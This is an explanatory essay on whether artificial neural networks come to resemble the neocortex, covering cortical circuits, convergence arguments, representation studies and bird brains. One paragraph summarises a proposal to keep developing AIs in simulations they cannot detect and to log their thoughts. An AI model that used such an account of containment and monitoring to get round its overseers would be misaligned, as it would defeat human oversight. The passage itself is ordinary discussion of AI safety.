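# Do artificial neural networks converge on the organisation of the neocortex?

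## What the neocortex is and what resembling it would mean

The neocortex is the layered outer sheet of the mammalian brain. It supports perception, language, planning and much voluntary action. Only mammals have one, although birds have comparable abilities that rely on differently structured brain tissue. An artificial neural network is a computer program that learns from examples by adjusting many numerical connection strengths. Engineers based the idea loosely on neurons decades ago and have since mostly kept whatever designs worked, with little regard for brain anatomy. Some researchers nevertheless argue that such networks will come to resemble the neocortex, because training, evolutionary search or AI systems that redesign themselves push towards solutions that natural selection already found.

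Whether artificial neural networks converge on the organisation of the neocortex depends heavily on what counts as a resemblance. A network might encode photographs much as a monkey's visual system does and still contain nothing like a cortical layer.

### The cortical sheet

The human cerebral cortex, most of which is neocortex, has about 16 billion neurons (Leopold, Strick and colleagues, *Functional Architecture of the Cerebral Cortex*). The cortex is a thin sheet, about 2 millimetres thick in the rhesus monkey, and in large-brained mammals it folds to fit inside the skull.

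Anatomists conventionally divide the neocortex into six layers, numbered from the surface inwards. Layer 4 receives most of the input from the thalamus, a structure deep in the brain through which nearly all sensory signals reach the cortex. Layers 2 and 3 send their output to other cortical regions. Layer 5 has large cells that send fibres to structures below the cortex and, from motor areas, to the spinal cord. Layer 6 sends fibres back to the thalamus. *Functional constraints in the evolution of brain circuits* gives this summary, which is a simplification. Some thalamic nuclei largely bypass layer 4 and send their fibres to layers 1 and 5, as Leopold and colleagues point out.

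Excitatory neurons raise the activity of the cells they contact, and inhibitory neurons lower it. Harris and Shepherd (2015), in *The neocortical circuit*, report that at least 80% of neocortical neurons are excitatory, and sort these cells by where their fibres go: to other parts of the cortex and nearby brain regions, to the brainstem and spinal cord, or mainly to the thalamus. Inhibitory cells mostly act locally, and different types have different targets. One type contacts the cell body of excitatory neurons, and another contacts their outer branches. A third type mainly inhibits other inhibitory cells, so its firing reduces the inhibition of nearby excitatory cells.

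A typical signal enters at layer 4, passes to layers 2 and 3 and goes on to layer 5. But every excitatory class also receives input from outside the local patch, and most send output beyond it. Connections within the circuit are sparse. A cubic millimetre of rodent neocortex holds about 100,000 neurons, which could form 10 billion pairs, but only about a billion synapses, the contact points between cells. By one estimate, more than half of those synapses belong to fibres from elsewhere, and two connected cells usually share four or five. On those figures, roughly one in a hundred possible pairs is connected.

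The sheet is divided into cortical areas, patches with their own connections and functions. The anatomist Korbinian Brodmann distinguished 52 of them early in the twentieth century by the size, density and layering of their cells, as *Proteomic features of gray matter layers and superficial white matter* recounts. In the primate visual system, the areas form a rough hierarchy. The primary visual cortex (V1) responds to local features such as the orientation of an edge, and area V4 responds to more complex shapes. The inferior temporal (IT) cortex, the last stage of the pathway for recognising objects, responds to whole objects. Anatomists infer this order partly from the layers where fibres end, since fibres from a lower area tend to end in layer 4 of a higher one. Many of the fibres that run back down the hierarchy end in layer 1, where they may let higher areas adjust the responses of lower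 ones.

This hierarchy is only rough. The philosopher Philipp Haueis and the neuroscientist Daniel Margulies (2026) discuss area V4 as an awkward case in *Developing Concepts for Neuroscience*. They note that V4 sits in the middle of the visual hierarchy, judged by what its cells represent, yet has more connections with other areas than any other area in the macaque data they cite. Leopold and colleagues describe a broader change in the field, from a picture of a hierarchy to one of a web.

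Many areas also contain a cortical map, in which neighbouring neurons respond to similar things. V1 has a map of the visual field. In cats, ferrets and monkeys, it also has a map of orientation. Cells that prefer the same edge angle are grouped in patches, and the preferred angle turns through its full range around points called "pinwheels".

The neocortex relies on constantly exchanging signals with the thalamus, the striatum (which helps select actions) and the hippocampus (which helps store memories). A chatbot or an image classifier has no separate parts like these, so comparing one with the neocortex means comparing a whole system with part of another.

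### One circuit or many?

Cortical areas look more alike under the microscope than their functions would suggest. In the 1950s the physiologist Vernon Mountcastle recorded from the touch cortex of cats and found that cells stacked vertically through the cortical sheet responded to similar stimuli. He called such a stack a column. According to Information Philosopher's *Vernon Mountcastle*, he proposed in 1978 that all parts of the neocortex operate through a common principle. His later review, *The columnar organization of the neocortex* (1997), made a more guarded claim that local circuits share a basic design within a large region, but their cell types, connections and mode of processing may vary between regions.

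A newer version of the idea, the canonical microcircuit, drops the column's fixed boundaries. It is a pattern of connections between cell types that supposedly repeats across the whole cortical sheet. In this circuit, excitation and inhibition are inseparable, and excitation from within the cortex is stronger than excitation from the thalamus. Harris and Shepherd compare cortical areas to hands and feet, which have the same bones and muscles in the same order but differ in proportions, and therefore in use.

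If the same circuit serves every area of the neocortex, an artificial network would need to arrive at only one design to share its basic organisation, but if the circuits differ between areas, there is no single design to converge on.

The best-known evidence for uniformity comes from ferrets. In newborn animals, surgeons removed the normal inputs to the auditory thalamus, and fibres from the eye grew in instead, so the auditory cortex developed with visual signals arriving along its usual route. Sharma, Angelucci and Sur (2000), in *Induction of visual orientation modules in auditory cortex*, imaged four such ferrets and three normal ones. Cells in the rewired auditory cortex preferred particular edge angles, as sharply as cells in normal V1. They also formed an orientation map, though a less orderly one, with 1.1 pinwheels per square millimetre against 4.5 in V1. Long-range connections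 within the area shifted from the band typical of auditory cortex towards the scattered patches of V1, but did not quite match them.

The ferrets could also use the rewired tissue. *Against cortical reorganisation* (Makin and Krakauer, 2023) describes a follow-up in which rewired ferrets learned to respond differently to lights and sounds, and could still do so when they had to rely mainly on the rewired pathway for vision. Destroying the rewired auditory cortex abolished the visual response.

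According to Jacob Cannell's 2015 essay *The Brain as a Universal Learning Machine*, Jeff Hawkins's 2004 book *On Intelligence* popularised the ferret work as evidence for a single cortical learning algorithm and helped spread it among AI researchers. Cannell concludes that auditory cortex can become visual cortex "just by receiving visual data", and that the neocortex is a mostly uniform set of general-purpose modules that acquire their content through learning. He concedes that the rewired cortex works less well than normal visual cortex, and suggests that crude surgery may be the reason.

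That claim goes further than the ferret experiments support. Makin and Krakauer argue that auditory cortex could handle vision because it already resembled visual cortex: both take thalamic input in layer 4, amplify it through recurrent excitation and shape it with inhibition. Nobody knows whether prefrontal cortex, which lacks those features, could have handled vision too. And the behavioural test required the animals to detect a light, which does not show that they used the new orientation map. The argument from similar circuits still partly supports the idea of uniformity. If two sensory areas can swap inputs because their circuits are alike, then there is uniformity at least among primary sensory areas, but the argument weakens the case for extending that conclusion to the whole neocortex.

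Cell counts make that leap harder to justify. Early studies found 80 to 120 neurons in a cylinder 30 micrometres wide through the depth of the cortical sheet, across several areas and species. The main exception was primate V1, with 270. *The large numbers of minicolumns in the primary visual cortex of humans* reports these counts and later work that contradicts them. *Cell and neuron densities in the primary motor cortex of primates* reports about 158,600 neurons under each square millimetre of V1 in one owl monkey, but only 50,000 in its primary motor cortex.

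Layering varies as well. Beul and Hilgetag (2015), in *Towards a "canonical" agranular cortical microcircuit*, object that the canonical circuit is based on V1, perhaps the most extreme area, with very dense cells in very distinct layers. Most areas have blurrier layers, and at the other extreme are "agranular" areas with sparse cells and poor layering. Beul and Hilgetag think it unlikely that the connections stay the same while the tissue around them changes so much. Harris and Shepherd answer that areas share rules of connection between genetically defined classes of cell, and that those rules can hold whether the classes sit in separate layers or intermingle. On their account, motor cortex may even have a rudimentary layer 4 that shows up in gene markers. Their answer is reasonable, but most of their evidence comes from the sensory and motor cortex of rodents, so it is largely untested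 in the association areas of primates.

The column is less well supported than the microcircuit. Haueis and Margulies recommend that neuroscientists stop treating it as the building block of the neocortex. Stained tissue shows no boundaries between columns, and in cat V1 about 90% of synapses link to neurons more than 100 micrometres away, well outside the narrow "minicolumn" that Mountcastle later proposed. In the auditory cortex, maps often occupy only some layers. Columns are also present in some animals and absent in others, without obvious effect. About 30% of the squirrel monkeys examined lacked the columns that separate input from the two eyes.

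One recent experiment suggests how both camps could be partly right. Powell, Hein and colleagues (2024), in *Common modular architecture across diverse cortical areas in early development*, imaged spontaneous activity in five cortical areas of young ferrets, one to two weeks before the eyes and ear canals open. All five, including prefrontal cortex, had patches of co-active cells at nearly the same average spacing, 0.83 to 0.92 millimetres. Areas may start out alike and become different as their inputs shape them. Similar spacing does not show that the areas perform the same computation, however, and the *Science* article *The atoms of neural computation* found no consensus on whether a canonical circuit exists, nearly four decades after the idea appeared.

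### What an artificial network is

A unit in an artificial network is a number that the program computes from other numbers. It takes the outputs $x_i$ of other units, multiplies each by a weight $w_i$, adds them up with a constant $b$, and applies a simple function $f$:

$$y = f\Big(\sum_i w_i x_i + b\Big)$$

Often $f$ just turns negative totals into zero. Without some such bend, any stack of layers would collapse into one big weighted sum.

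The units of an artificial neural network form layers, each of which feeds the next. Each layer is a stage of processing, so a stack of them is more like a chain of cortical areas than like the six anatomical layers inside one area.

To train a network, an engineer chooses a loss $L$, a number that measures how wrong the outputs are. For an image classifier it might be large when the network gives the correct label a low probability. Gradient descent then moves every weight a small step in the direction that reduces the loss:

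$$w \leftarrow w - \eta \frac{\partial L}{\partial w}$$

Here $\eta$ sets the step size. The backpropagation algorithm computes all the slopes $\partial L/\partial w$ in one sweep from the output back to the input. After enough examples, the weights settle at useful values. Training changes only the weights, not the architecture, which is the engineer's fixed plan of units, connections and operations.

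In a convolutional network, which suits images, each unit takes input from a small patch, such as three pixels by three, and a whole grid of units shares the same nine weights. Weights that detect vertical edges in one corner therefore detect them everywhere. Later layers combine these results over larger and larger regions. Kunihiko Fukushima modelled the forerunner of this design, the neocognitron of 1980, on David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel's account of cells in the visual cortex. So when a convolutional network resembles the visual system, some of the resemblance was designed in.

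The transformer, the basis of today's large language models, has no such ancestry. It cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and represents each token as a list of numbers. From each list it computes three more: a query, a key and a value. An operation called attention compares a token's query with the keys of other tokens and mixes their values in proportion to the match:

$$\mathrm{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^\top}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V$$

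$Q$, $K$ and $V$ contain the queries, keys and values, $d$ is the length of a key, and softmax turns the scores into positive weights that sum to one. Ordinary layers of units then process each token separately. Attention can reach a token a thousand places back as easily as the previous one, whereas in a brain a longer connection takes more space, energy and time.

### Four levels of resemblance

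Someone who calls a network "brain-like" could mean any of four things.

- Representation is the pattern of activity with which a network or brain region encodes an input. Convolutional networks trained on photographs, for example, develop early units that respond to edges at particular angles, as cells in V1 do.
- Division of labour concerns which parts do which work. Damage to one part of the human visual cortex can take away colour vision and spare most other sight. A network would match the brain here if disabling one group of its units (an ablation) ruined one task and left the others alone.
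- Spatial layout is about where things are, and the orientation map is the standard example. Only a network whose units have positions can match it, and in most networks they have none.
- Circuit covers the types of cell, the wiring between them and the learning rule that changes the connections. A network with separate excitatory and inhibitory units, wired from a layer 4 to layers 2 and 3 and on to a layer 5, would match part of the cortical circuit. In an ordinary network a single unit can excite some of its targets and inhibit others.

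Even among animals, two species can match in representation but differ in layout. Cats and rats both have V1 cells sharply tuned to edges at one angle. In cats these cells form orderly columns, but Haueis and Margulies note that rats have no orientation columns.

Different wiring can also produce the same preference. In cats, a layer 4 cell gets its preferred orientation by combining thalamic inputs whose receptive fields line up, some responding to light and others to dark. In tree shrews, light and dark inputs go to separate sublayers of layer 4, and according to Harris and Shepherd they combine to produce an orientation preference only in layers 2 and 3.

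Suppose the first layer of a convolutional network has learned edge filters much like the preferences of V1 cells. An engineer can shuffle those filters, moving each one's outgoing connections along with it, and the network will give the same answer to every image. The order of the filters carries no information, so nothing in it corresponds to an orientation map. The layer also has no inhibitory cells or thalamic input, and each filter is a single weighted sum tuned by backpropagation. Even if the layer's activity matched recordings from V1 very closely, the match would not be evidence about cortical layout or wiring.

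## The argument that different systems should arrive at the same design

Convolutional networks learn V1-like edge detectors without anyone programming them in. A popular explanation is an analogy with biology, where unrelated animals often evolve the same trait because they face the same demands. Cao and Yamins (2021), in *Explanatory models in neuroscience*, give the example of fins, which evolved separately in several lineages.

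The argument that machines will converge on the neocortex in the same way has four premises:

1. The machine and the brain face the same problem.
2. Only a few designs solve that problem well.
3. Both evolution and the process that shapes the machine can reach one of those designs.
4. The constraints that shaped the neocortex, such as the cost of long fibres, also bind the machine.

A shared problem is mainly a reason to expect shared representations. Two systems that recognise objects in the same kind of scene have to pick up the same regularities, and if the problem breaks into separable parts, they may also divide the work in similar ways. If there are few good designs, the resemblance we should expect depends on what "design" means. There may be few good ways to encode a photograph but countless ways to arrange the units that encode it. The fact that a search can reach a good design is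 not evidence of resemblance at any particular level, unless the search works the way the brain learns, which would be a resemblance in circuit.

Different systems should arrive at the same layout, and at most of the same circuit, only if they share constraints. A penalty on distance would favour some arrangements of filters over others, and a limit on energy or genome size might favour some circuits. Without such constraints, the argument gives no reason to expect an artificial network to develop a cortical map or a layer 4, however hard the problem is.

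### Why a hard problem might have few solutions

Cao and Yamins wanted to explain why networks trained only to name objects could predict activity in the visual cortex of monkeys. They answer that the harder a task is, the fewer systems can do it, and the more alike any two of those systems should be. They call this the contravariance principle, and they count task A as harder than task B if every solution to A also solves B. For example, many kinds of network could tell two simple shapes apart on a grey background, but far fewer can sort real photographs into a thousand categories.

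The definition is too weak to establish the principle. It makes the solutions to A a subset of the solutions to B, but even the members of a small subset can be nothing like each other. Cao and Yamins accept that how tightly a task constrains its solutions is an empirical question. They also say that the argument would fail if several very different solutions were possible, whether only one happened to evolve or several did. In either case, a network that solves the task need not look like the brain.

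The principle was informal until Yamins and Nayebi (2026), in *Contravariance Theory*, proved a version of it. They compare two layered networks, A and B, on the same inputs. The networks are weakly aligned at a layer if one fixed linear map, plus a constant, turns the activity of A into the activity of B:

$$z^B(x) = T\,z^A(x) + a$$

Here $z^A(x)$ is the vector of weighted sums that input $x$ produces in the units of A, before the nonlinear function $f$ is applied. Strong alignment is much stricter, because it requires each unit in A to have its own partner in B that responds in the same way, up to a change of scale.

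Their first theorem gives conditions under which weak alignment implies strong alignment. Take units that turn negative totals into zero. Each one puts a kink in what the next layer receives, at the point where its total crosses zero, and no invertible linear map can smooth a kink away. So if linear maps connect the two networks both at this layer and at the next, the kinks must line up, and each kink belongs to a particular unit. Let $d$ be the number of units in A's layer, and let $m$ be the smallest number of units that any network of the same general plan must really use there to do the task. Then

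$$\text{fraction of units with a partner} \;\ge\; \frac{m}{d}$$

If the layer has 100 units and no network can do the task with fewer than 80, at least 80 of the 100 have partners. A task is hard in this sense if $m$ is large.

Under a second theorem, if two minimal networks (roughly, networks without redundant units) are weakly aligned at the last layer, their units also match at the earlier layers, except for a vanishingly small set of weight settings. Yamins and Nayebi conclude that convergence between artificial networks and brains is probably inevitable for minimal solutions to hard enough tasks.

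That conclusion depends heavily on the systems being minimal. Yamins and Nayebi leave open whether real brains and trained networks are minimal, and whether learning avoids the exceptional settings. Solé and Seoane (2022), in *Evolution of Brains and Computers*, point out that neurons can die without major consequences for brain function, so brains evidently have some spare capacity. Spare copies of the same unit would be little problem for the theorem, but extra units that do something else might be. The theorems also treat a brain as a layered network of simple units, which it is not. Even strong alignment allows any rearrangement of the units, so it could hold perfectly between a brain with an orientation map and a network without one.

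### Cannell's universal learning machine

Jacob Cannell reached a similar conclusion from a different direction in *The Brain as a Universal Learning Machine*. He defines a universal learning machine as a system that starts with only a weak initial preference among possible programs, a utility function that scores outcomes, and the machinery of learning, and learns everything else. Cannell thinks the brain is such a machine. Besides the ferret experiments, he cites brain scans of blind people who find their way by listening to echoes, which showed that they relied mainly on cortex that would normally handle vision.

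He predicts that if the brain works well because it is a general learner, AI engineers who want general ability will end up building general learners too, and will not need to design each mental faculty by hand. He calls this architecture "the natural ideal" and thinks that successful designs will probably be very similar to the brain. He grants that a practical learner needs some built-in preferences, but judges from the success of deep learning that it needs "just a little". In 2015 he expected most further progress to come from computing power and learned content, and comparatively little from new architectures.

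Cannell also expects the resulting minds to be somewhat like human ones, because similar learning algorithms will run on similar data. For safety, he infers that controlling training is the most natural way to control what an AI becomes. He thinks developers should raise new designs in simulated worlds without computer technology, keep the AI from knowing that it is in a simulation, log its thoughts, and move designs to more realistic worlds only if they behave well. He admits that this doesn't settle how an AI should acquire good values, and proposes studying how humans acquire theirs.

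Part of the prediction has held up well, since general learners with large amounts of data did displace hand-built systems. But the inference that a general learner will be similar to the brain is weak. Cannell compares universal learners to Turing machines, idealised computers that can all compute the same things. Turing machines can have very different internal workings, so two general learners could likewise acquire the same abilities with quite different circuits.

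The inference to human-like minds also has a gap. Cannell defines the utility function as separate from the learning machinery, so an AI could learn the way the brain does, and even form the same representations, but still pursue different goals. His clearest statement of the idea also assumes the learner has "something like a human body", which a chatbot lacks.

### Why differences can make a parallel informative

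Simony, Grossman and Malach (2024) argue in *Brain-machine convergent evolution* that parallels between artificial networks and brains are informative because the two systems are so different. Neuroscientists sometimes cite the same differences as a reason that artificial networks cannot explain anything about brains. In an article from Weizmann USA, Malach compares the case to aeroplanes, whose wings are similar to those of insects, birds and mammals.

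Finding a feature in two independent systems is much better evidence that the task requires it than finding it in one. Suppose that one system in ten has the feature by accident. Two independent systems would both have it by accident only once in a hundred cases, whereas both would always have it if the task required it.

Simony and colleagues apply the idea to grid cells, which are found in the entorhinal cortex, next to the hippocampus, and fire at regularly spaced locations as an animal moves about. JPEG compression describes each small patch of an image as a mixture of fixed wave patterns and discards most of the detail that viewers would hardly miss. Simony and colleagues show that grid cells can serve as similar building blocks for a compressed description. The parallel suggests that grid cells help compress information, a function that nobody had assumed in making the comparison, although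 a working model does not establish that the brain uses them this way.

This argument is in tension with the premise of shared constraints. The more a machine differs from a brain in materials, energy supply and history, the more we can learn about the task from a parallel between them. But those same differences make parallels in layout and circuitry less likely, just as an aeroplane has wings like a bird but no feathers.

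### The Platonic representation hypothesis

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that artificial neural networks trained with different goals and on different kinds of data, such as images and text, are "converging to a shared statistical model of reality in their representation spaces". The name refers to Plato's cave, where prisoners see only the shadows of things. In the analogy, photographs and sentences are shadows of the same world.

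Huh and colleagues suggest three pressures towards convergence. First, fewer representations suit a network that must do many tasks, which is the contravariance principle. Second, the best solution is more likely to be among those a larger network can express. Third, deep networks tend to find simple fits to their data, and they expect this bias to grow with network size. The last two pressures support the premise that the search can reach a good design.

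"Statistical model of reality" can sound grander than it is. Huh and colleagues give it an exact meaning in an idealised world of separate events, where every observation corresponds to exactly one event and loses nothing. A network there learns to tell pairs of observations that occurred close together in time from pairs picked at random. With enough data and a suitable representation $f$, it reaches

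$$\langle f(x_a), f(x_b)\rangle = \log\frac{P(x_a \mid x_b)}{P(x_a)} + c$$

The left side measures how similar the codes for observations $x_a$ and $x_b$ are. The fraction compares the chance of $x_a$ occurring near $x_b$ with the chance of it occurring at all, and $c$ is a constant. Observations that occur together more often than chance predicts therefore get similar codes. Since each picture and each description stands for one event, the fractions are the same for pictures as for words, and a network that learns from either ends up with the same similarities. Huh and colleagues tested this with colours and found that co-occurrence in photographs and co-occurrence in text both gave roughly the same arrangement as human colour perception.

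Real observations are not one-to-one. A caption leaves out most of what a photograph shows, and no photograph conveys "I believe in the freedom of speech", a counterexample that Huh and colleagues discuss. They suggest that the amount of information two kinds of data share limits how closely their representations can agree. In line with this, vision and language models agreed more closely when the captions were more detailed.

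The measured agreement is modest. Huh and colleagues used captioned pictures to check how many of a picture's nearest neighbours in a vision model were also its caption's nearest neighbours in a language model. Better language models scored higher, but the top score was about 0.16 out of 1, or fewer than two shared neighbours in ten. Two unrelated representations would score about 0.01 on a sample of 1,024 pairs.

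Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, repeated the comparison with a control. They shuffled the pairing of captions and pictures to measure how much similarity arises by chance. Most of the apparent convergence then disappeared on measures that compare the whole geometry of two representations. Larger models had scored higher partly because they have more dimensions and more layers from which researchers could pick the best match. On one such measure, the correlation between similarity and language ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45, while for shared neighbours it stayed near 0.85. This suggests that more capable models increasingly place the same items close together, but that the distances among all the items do not converge in the same way.

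Philosophical critics have objected to the word "reality". *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) accepts that representations align, but rejects the inference that they capture a deeper truth behind the data. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) proposes a more modest reading, that models converge on a shared statistical model of whatever structure generates their observations. This reading is enough for a comparison with the neocortex, because brains also learn from observations of that structure. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) uses the hypothesis to predict that larger and more broadly trained models should match brain recordings better, but none of these arguments concerns cortical maps or cell types.

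### Borrowed design

Engineers took the idea of convolution from the visual cortex, so a convolutional network and a visual system are not independent cases. The Transmitter's *The brain holds no exclusive rights on how to create intelligence* lists other ideas taken from the brain, including storing information in connection strengths and dropout, which switches off random units during training and has a parallel in synapses that fail to transmit. If engineers copy a feature, it will be in the machine whether or not the task requires it, so calculations of how unlikely a chance match would be no longer apply.

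Cao and Yamins answer that the networks that best matched the brain came from computer vision researchers who wanted to win image-recognition contests and knew hardly any neuroscience. This rules out the possibility that somebody tuned the networks to fit the brain recordings. It does not make the designs independent, because, as Cao and Yamins acknowledge, the researchers used models with a distant origin in neuroscience.

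Engineers copied the convolutional architecture from the brain and left the preferences of most filters to training. An untrained network with random weights has only the architecture. According to Yamins and Nayebi, such networks often predict brain activity well above chance, though usually less well than trained ones. Part of the match therefore comes from the architecture, some of it borrowed, and part comes from training. Daniel Bear, who worked with Yamins, similarly told Stanford's Wu Tsai Neurosciences Institute in *AI may help researchers unlock the deepest mysteries of the brain* that the match is "not entirely a coincidence" but is still remarkably good.

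Engineers dropped many borrowed ideas and kept those that worked, so the survival of convolution is evidence that it suits images, but not that an independent search would have found it. Machines may also resemble each other for reasons unrelated to the task. Huh and colleagues mention that researchers often aim for human-like behaviour, and that they favour designs that run well on the chips they have.

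### How much the brain learns

A different objection draws on *A critique of pure learning* (Zador, 2019), which argues that most animal behaviour comes from the genome. A colt can walk within hours of birth, and spiders are born ready to hunt. Deer mice raised by foster mothers of another species still dig the burrows of their own. If so much is in place before an animal has any experience, training a network on data may seem the wrong process to compare with the brain.

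Innate ability is compatible with convergence if, as Zador himself argues, natural selection also extracts regularities from the world, over generations. A network that starts from random weights has to make up for both evolution and a lifetime of learning, and he suggests that "supervised evolution" would be as good a name for its training as "supervised learning". Its training should then resemble evolution and learning combined.

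His point about the size of the genome is harder to answer. The human brain has about $10^{11}$ neurons with at least $10^3$ synapses each, and naming the target of one synapse takes about 37 bits. A full wiring list would need

$$10^{11} \times 10^{3} \times 37 \approx 3.7 \times 10^{15} \text{ bits}$$

The genome has about 3 billion letters of two bits each, so a list of every connection would be about 600,000 times too long to fit. Evolution can therefore pass on only rules for wiring. Zador calls this limit the genomic bottleneck, and repeating modules is one way to fit within it.

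The neocortex may repeat a similar circuit partly because that circuit has a short description, regardless of its function. A trained network doesn't need a short description, since engineers can copy every weight. Engineers still prefer short descriptions, and a transformer is essentially one block repeated many times. But that block looks nothing like a cortical circuit, which suggests that pressure for a short description can produce repetition without determining what gets repeated.

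Zador nevertheless argues that people ask machines to match human abilities so closely that "only a machine structured similarly to a brain can achieve it". In 2019 he listed language, reasoning and common sense among the areas where networks could not approach a four-year-old. Large language models have since mastered much of that list with an architecture that owes little to neuroscience, which is strong evidence against his claim as it applies to circuits.

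The theory of evolved modularity, which the psychologists Leda Cosmides and John Tooby popularised, challenges Cannell's argument more directly. It describes the mind as a collection of specialised programs, each of which evolved to solve a particular problem, such as recognising faces or avoiding predators. A reader defending the theory in the comments on Cannell's essay pointed out that specialised regions occupy much the same places in different people, and that damage to one can cause a specific loss, such as the inability to recognise faces. The reader also doubted that systems which need millions of labelled examples tell us much about brains, which learn from far fewer.

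Cannell replied, correctly, that damage cannot show whether a region's function is innate or learned, because a region that had learned its function would also lose it when damaged. He also called the rewired ferrets and the echolocators "decisive" against innate circuits for specific tasks in the cortex, which is too strong for the neocortex as a whole. The constant position of the regions is compatible with either view. Genes might specify the function of each region, or they might only steer fibres from the eye and ear to the usual places, where the regions then learn their functions.

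### Other routes to intelligence

The Transmitter article argues that AI and neuroscience will keep diverging, and the transformer is its main example. A transformer has no internal dynamics over time. It marks the order of words with numerical tags, and its working memory is the text itself, which gets longer at each step. Attention multiplies one set of activities by another, which would be awkward for neurons but is easy for digital computers, so engineers have no reason to limit themselves to what a neuron can do.

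Those who see convergence reply at a more abstract level. *Brain-AI convergence* lists properties that transformers and the neocortex supposedly share, such as learning from prediction errors and processing input through a hierarchy of attention. In The Transmitter's *Can an emerging field called ‘neural systems understanding’ explain the brain?*, Andrew Lampinen of Google DeepMind makes the narrower claim that once an architecture is "sufficiently decent", data and training affect its representations much more than the architecture does.

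If Lampinen is right, the transformer supports the case for convergence in representation but weakens the case for convergence in circuitry. When representations barely depend on the architecture, a shared representation is little reason to expect a shared architecture.

Physical constraints can produce similar wiring where they really apply. Solé and Seoane describe Rent's rule, which relates the number of elements $N$ in a block of a circuit to the number of connections $C$ that leave the block:

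$$C = k N^{p}$$

Here $k$ is the average number of connections per element. The exponent $p$ is about 0.8 for both brains and computer chips, which pack many elements into a small space where long wires are a disadvantage. But this similarity is between brains and chips, and the same chip can run a convolutional network, a transformer or a spreadsheet. The connections in those programs need not follow the layout of the chip's wires.

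### What would count for and against each premise

Researchers can test whether a shared problem matters by keeping the architecture fixed and changing the data or the task. If representations become more like the brain's as the training becomes more like an animal's experience, that supports the premise. If an untrained network matched the brain as well as a trained one, or if the choice of task made no difference, the shared problem would not explain the match.

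If few designs work, independent systems should grow more alike as their tasks get harder. The best evidence for this would come from architectures designed without drawing on neuroscience. Two equally capable systems that encode the same inputs in clearly different ways would be evidence against the idea that few representations work. For circuits, the evidence against it would be two animals with similar abilities but differently built brains.

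Repeated runs should show whether a search can reach the good designs. Similar results from different random starts, or from methods as different as gradient descent and simulated evolution, would suggest that it can. It would be evidence against this if the outcome depended mostly on the starting point, or if a brain-like design worked very well when engineers built it by hand but no search ever found it.

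The natural way to test the argument from shared constraints is to penalise distance or energy use in a network and see whether maps or separate cell types appear, then remove the penalty and see whether they disappear. A positive result would show that the constraint can produce cortical structure in a machine, but evidence that it applies to machines in general would have to come from systems that people build for ordinary use. If the most capable of these keep running on hardware that lets a program connect any two units with little penalty, and never develop anything like a cortical map, then the premise that they share the constraint is false.

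## A test from biology: how birds built intelligence without a neocortex

Mammals and birds last shared an ancestor about 320 million years ago, and birds never evolved a neocortex, yet some of them are very clever. Ravens plan for the future, crows count and use tools, and a grey parrot called Alex learned to count and identify objects. Chickadees keep track of tens of thousands of seeds they have hidden across a landscape. Quanta Magazine's *Intelligence Evolved at Least Twice in Vertebrate Animals* gives these examples. It also reports a comparison by the neuroscientist Onur Güntürkün, who thinks a bird with a 10-gram brain does much the same as a chimpanzee with a 400-gram one. Even if that overstates the bird's abilities, intelligence of this kind clearly doesn't require a neocortex.

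It is harder to say whether intelligence requires something organised like a neocortex. Birds might have evolved the same circuits independently and arranged them differently. Or they might have inherited the circuits from their common ancestor with mammals, in which case the circuits evolved only once and birds are poor evidence for convergence. Neuroscientists have debated this since the 1960s.

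### A forebrain made of clusters

All vertebrates have a pallium, the upper part of the forebrain. In mammals, most of it becomes neocortex, and other parts become the hippocampus, the olfactory cortex and some of the amygdala. Reptiles have a small, three-layered cortex. In birds, most pallial neurons sit in large clusters, which the neurobiologist Fernando García-Moreno described to Quanta as "unspecified balls of neurons".

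The dorsal ventricular ridge (DVR) makes up most of the bird pallium and handles much of a bird's sight and hearing. The hyperpallium, which processes a second stream of sensory signals, lies above the DVR, roughly where a mammal has its neocortex. Anatomists a century ago saw nothing like a cortex in either structure and concluded that bird behaviour was largely reflex.

That view began to change when Harvey Karten, a young neuroanatomist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, traced the connections in pigeon brains. In the DVR he found a circuit much like the one in the neocortex. One group of neurons receives signals from the thalamus and passes them to a second group, which integrates them. The second group drives a third, which sends the output to other parts of the brain. The hyperpallium has a circuit of the same kind. Rueda-Alaña, Senovilla-Ganzo and colleagues, in *Evolutionary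 convergence of sensory circuits in the pallium of amniotes*, match the stations as follows:

| Role in the circuit | Mammalian neocortex | Bird DVR | Bird hyperpallium |
|---|---|---|---|
| Receives thalamic input | Layer 4 | Entopallium (for vision) | Intercalated part |
| Integrates | Layers 2 and 3 | Dorsal nidopallium | Intermediate and densocellular parts |
| Sends output | Layers 5 and 6 | Arcopallium | Apical part |

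The matches are approximate. Some deep-layer neurons in mammals also integrate, and in the DVR much of the integration happens in a neighbouring region, the mesopallium.

In 1969 Karten concluded that birds and mammals had inherited the circuit from their common ancestor. *Functional constraints in the evolution of brain circuits* explains that his "equivalent cell hypothesis" treats the bird and mammal versions as homologous, meaning similar by descent. On this view, the circuit is arranged in layers in mammals and in clusters in birds.

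A few decades later the anatomist Luis Puelles compared embryos and concluded instead that the circuits of the neocortex and the DVR must have evolved separately. The neocortex grows from the dorsal part of the embryonic pallium, while the DVR grows mainly from the ventral part, which in mammals becomes olfactory cortex and amygdala.

*The chick pallium displays divergent expression patterns of chick orthologues* reports a test of six genes that mark the deep layers of the neocortex, where the output neurons are. If Karten was right, the same genes should mark the output neurons of the DVR. Only two of the six had expression patterns that matched the wiring.

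### Three papers in *Science*

In February 2025, *Science* published three studies that compared bird and mammal brains cell by cell. Two also followed the cells through development, so they could test both Karten's evidence and Puelles's in the same animals.

To track when neurons form in chicks, mice and geckos, Rueda-Alaña and colleagues injected a chemical label that dividing cells build into their DNA, which permanently marks neurons born around the time of the injection. In the mouse neocortex, output neurons form before the neurons that receive thalamic input, and the integrators of layers 2 and 3 form last. In the chick DVR, the neurons that receive thalamic input form first. In the chick hyperpallium, neurons born in the middle and late stages end up at all three stations, so birth date hardly affects where a neuron ends up. In geckos, the DVR develops like a chick's and the dorsal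 cortex more like a mouse's, though the gecko data come from only two or three embryos per stage.

The same team then measured which genes were active in individual early-born neurons, about 3,100 from chicks and 3,600 from mice, and used a program to group the cells by similarity. Four of the six groups of excitatory neurons came almost entirely from one species, but none of the four groups of inhibitory neurons did. So chicks and mice share their types of inhibitory neuron but mostly not their types of excitatory neuron, and the excitatory neurons form the three stations.

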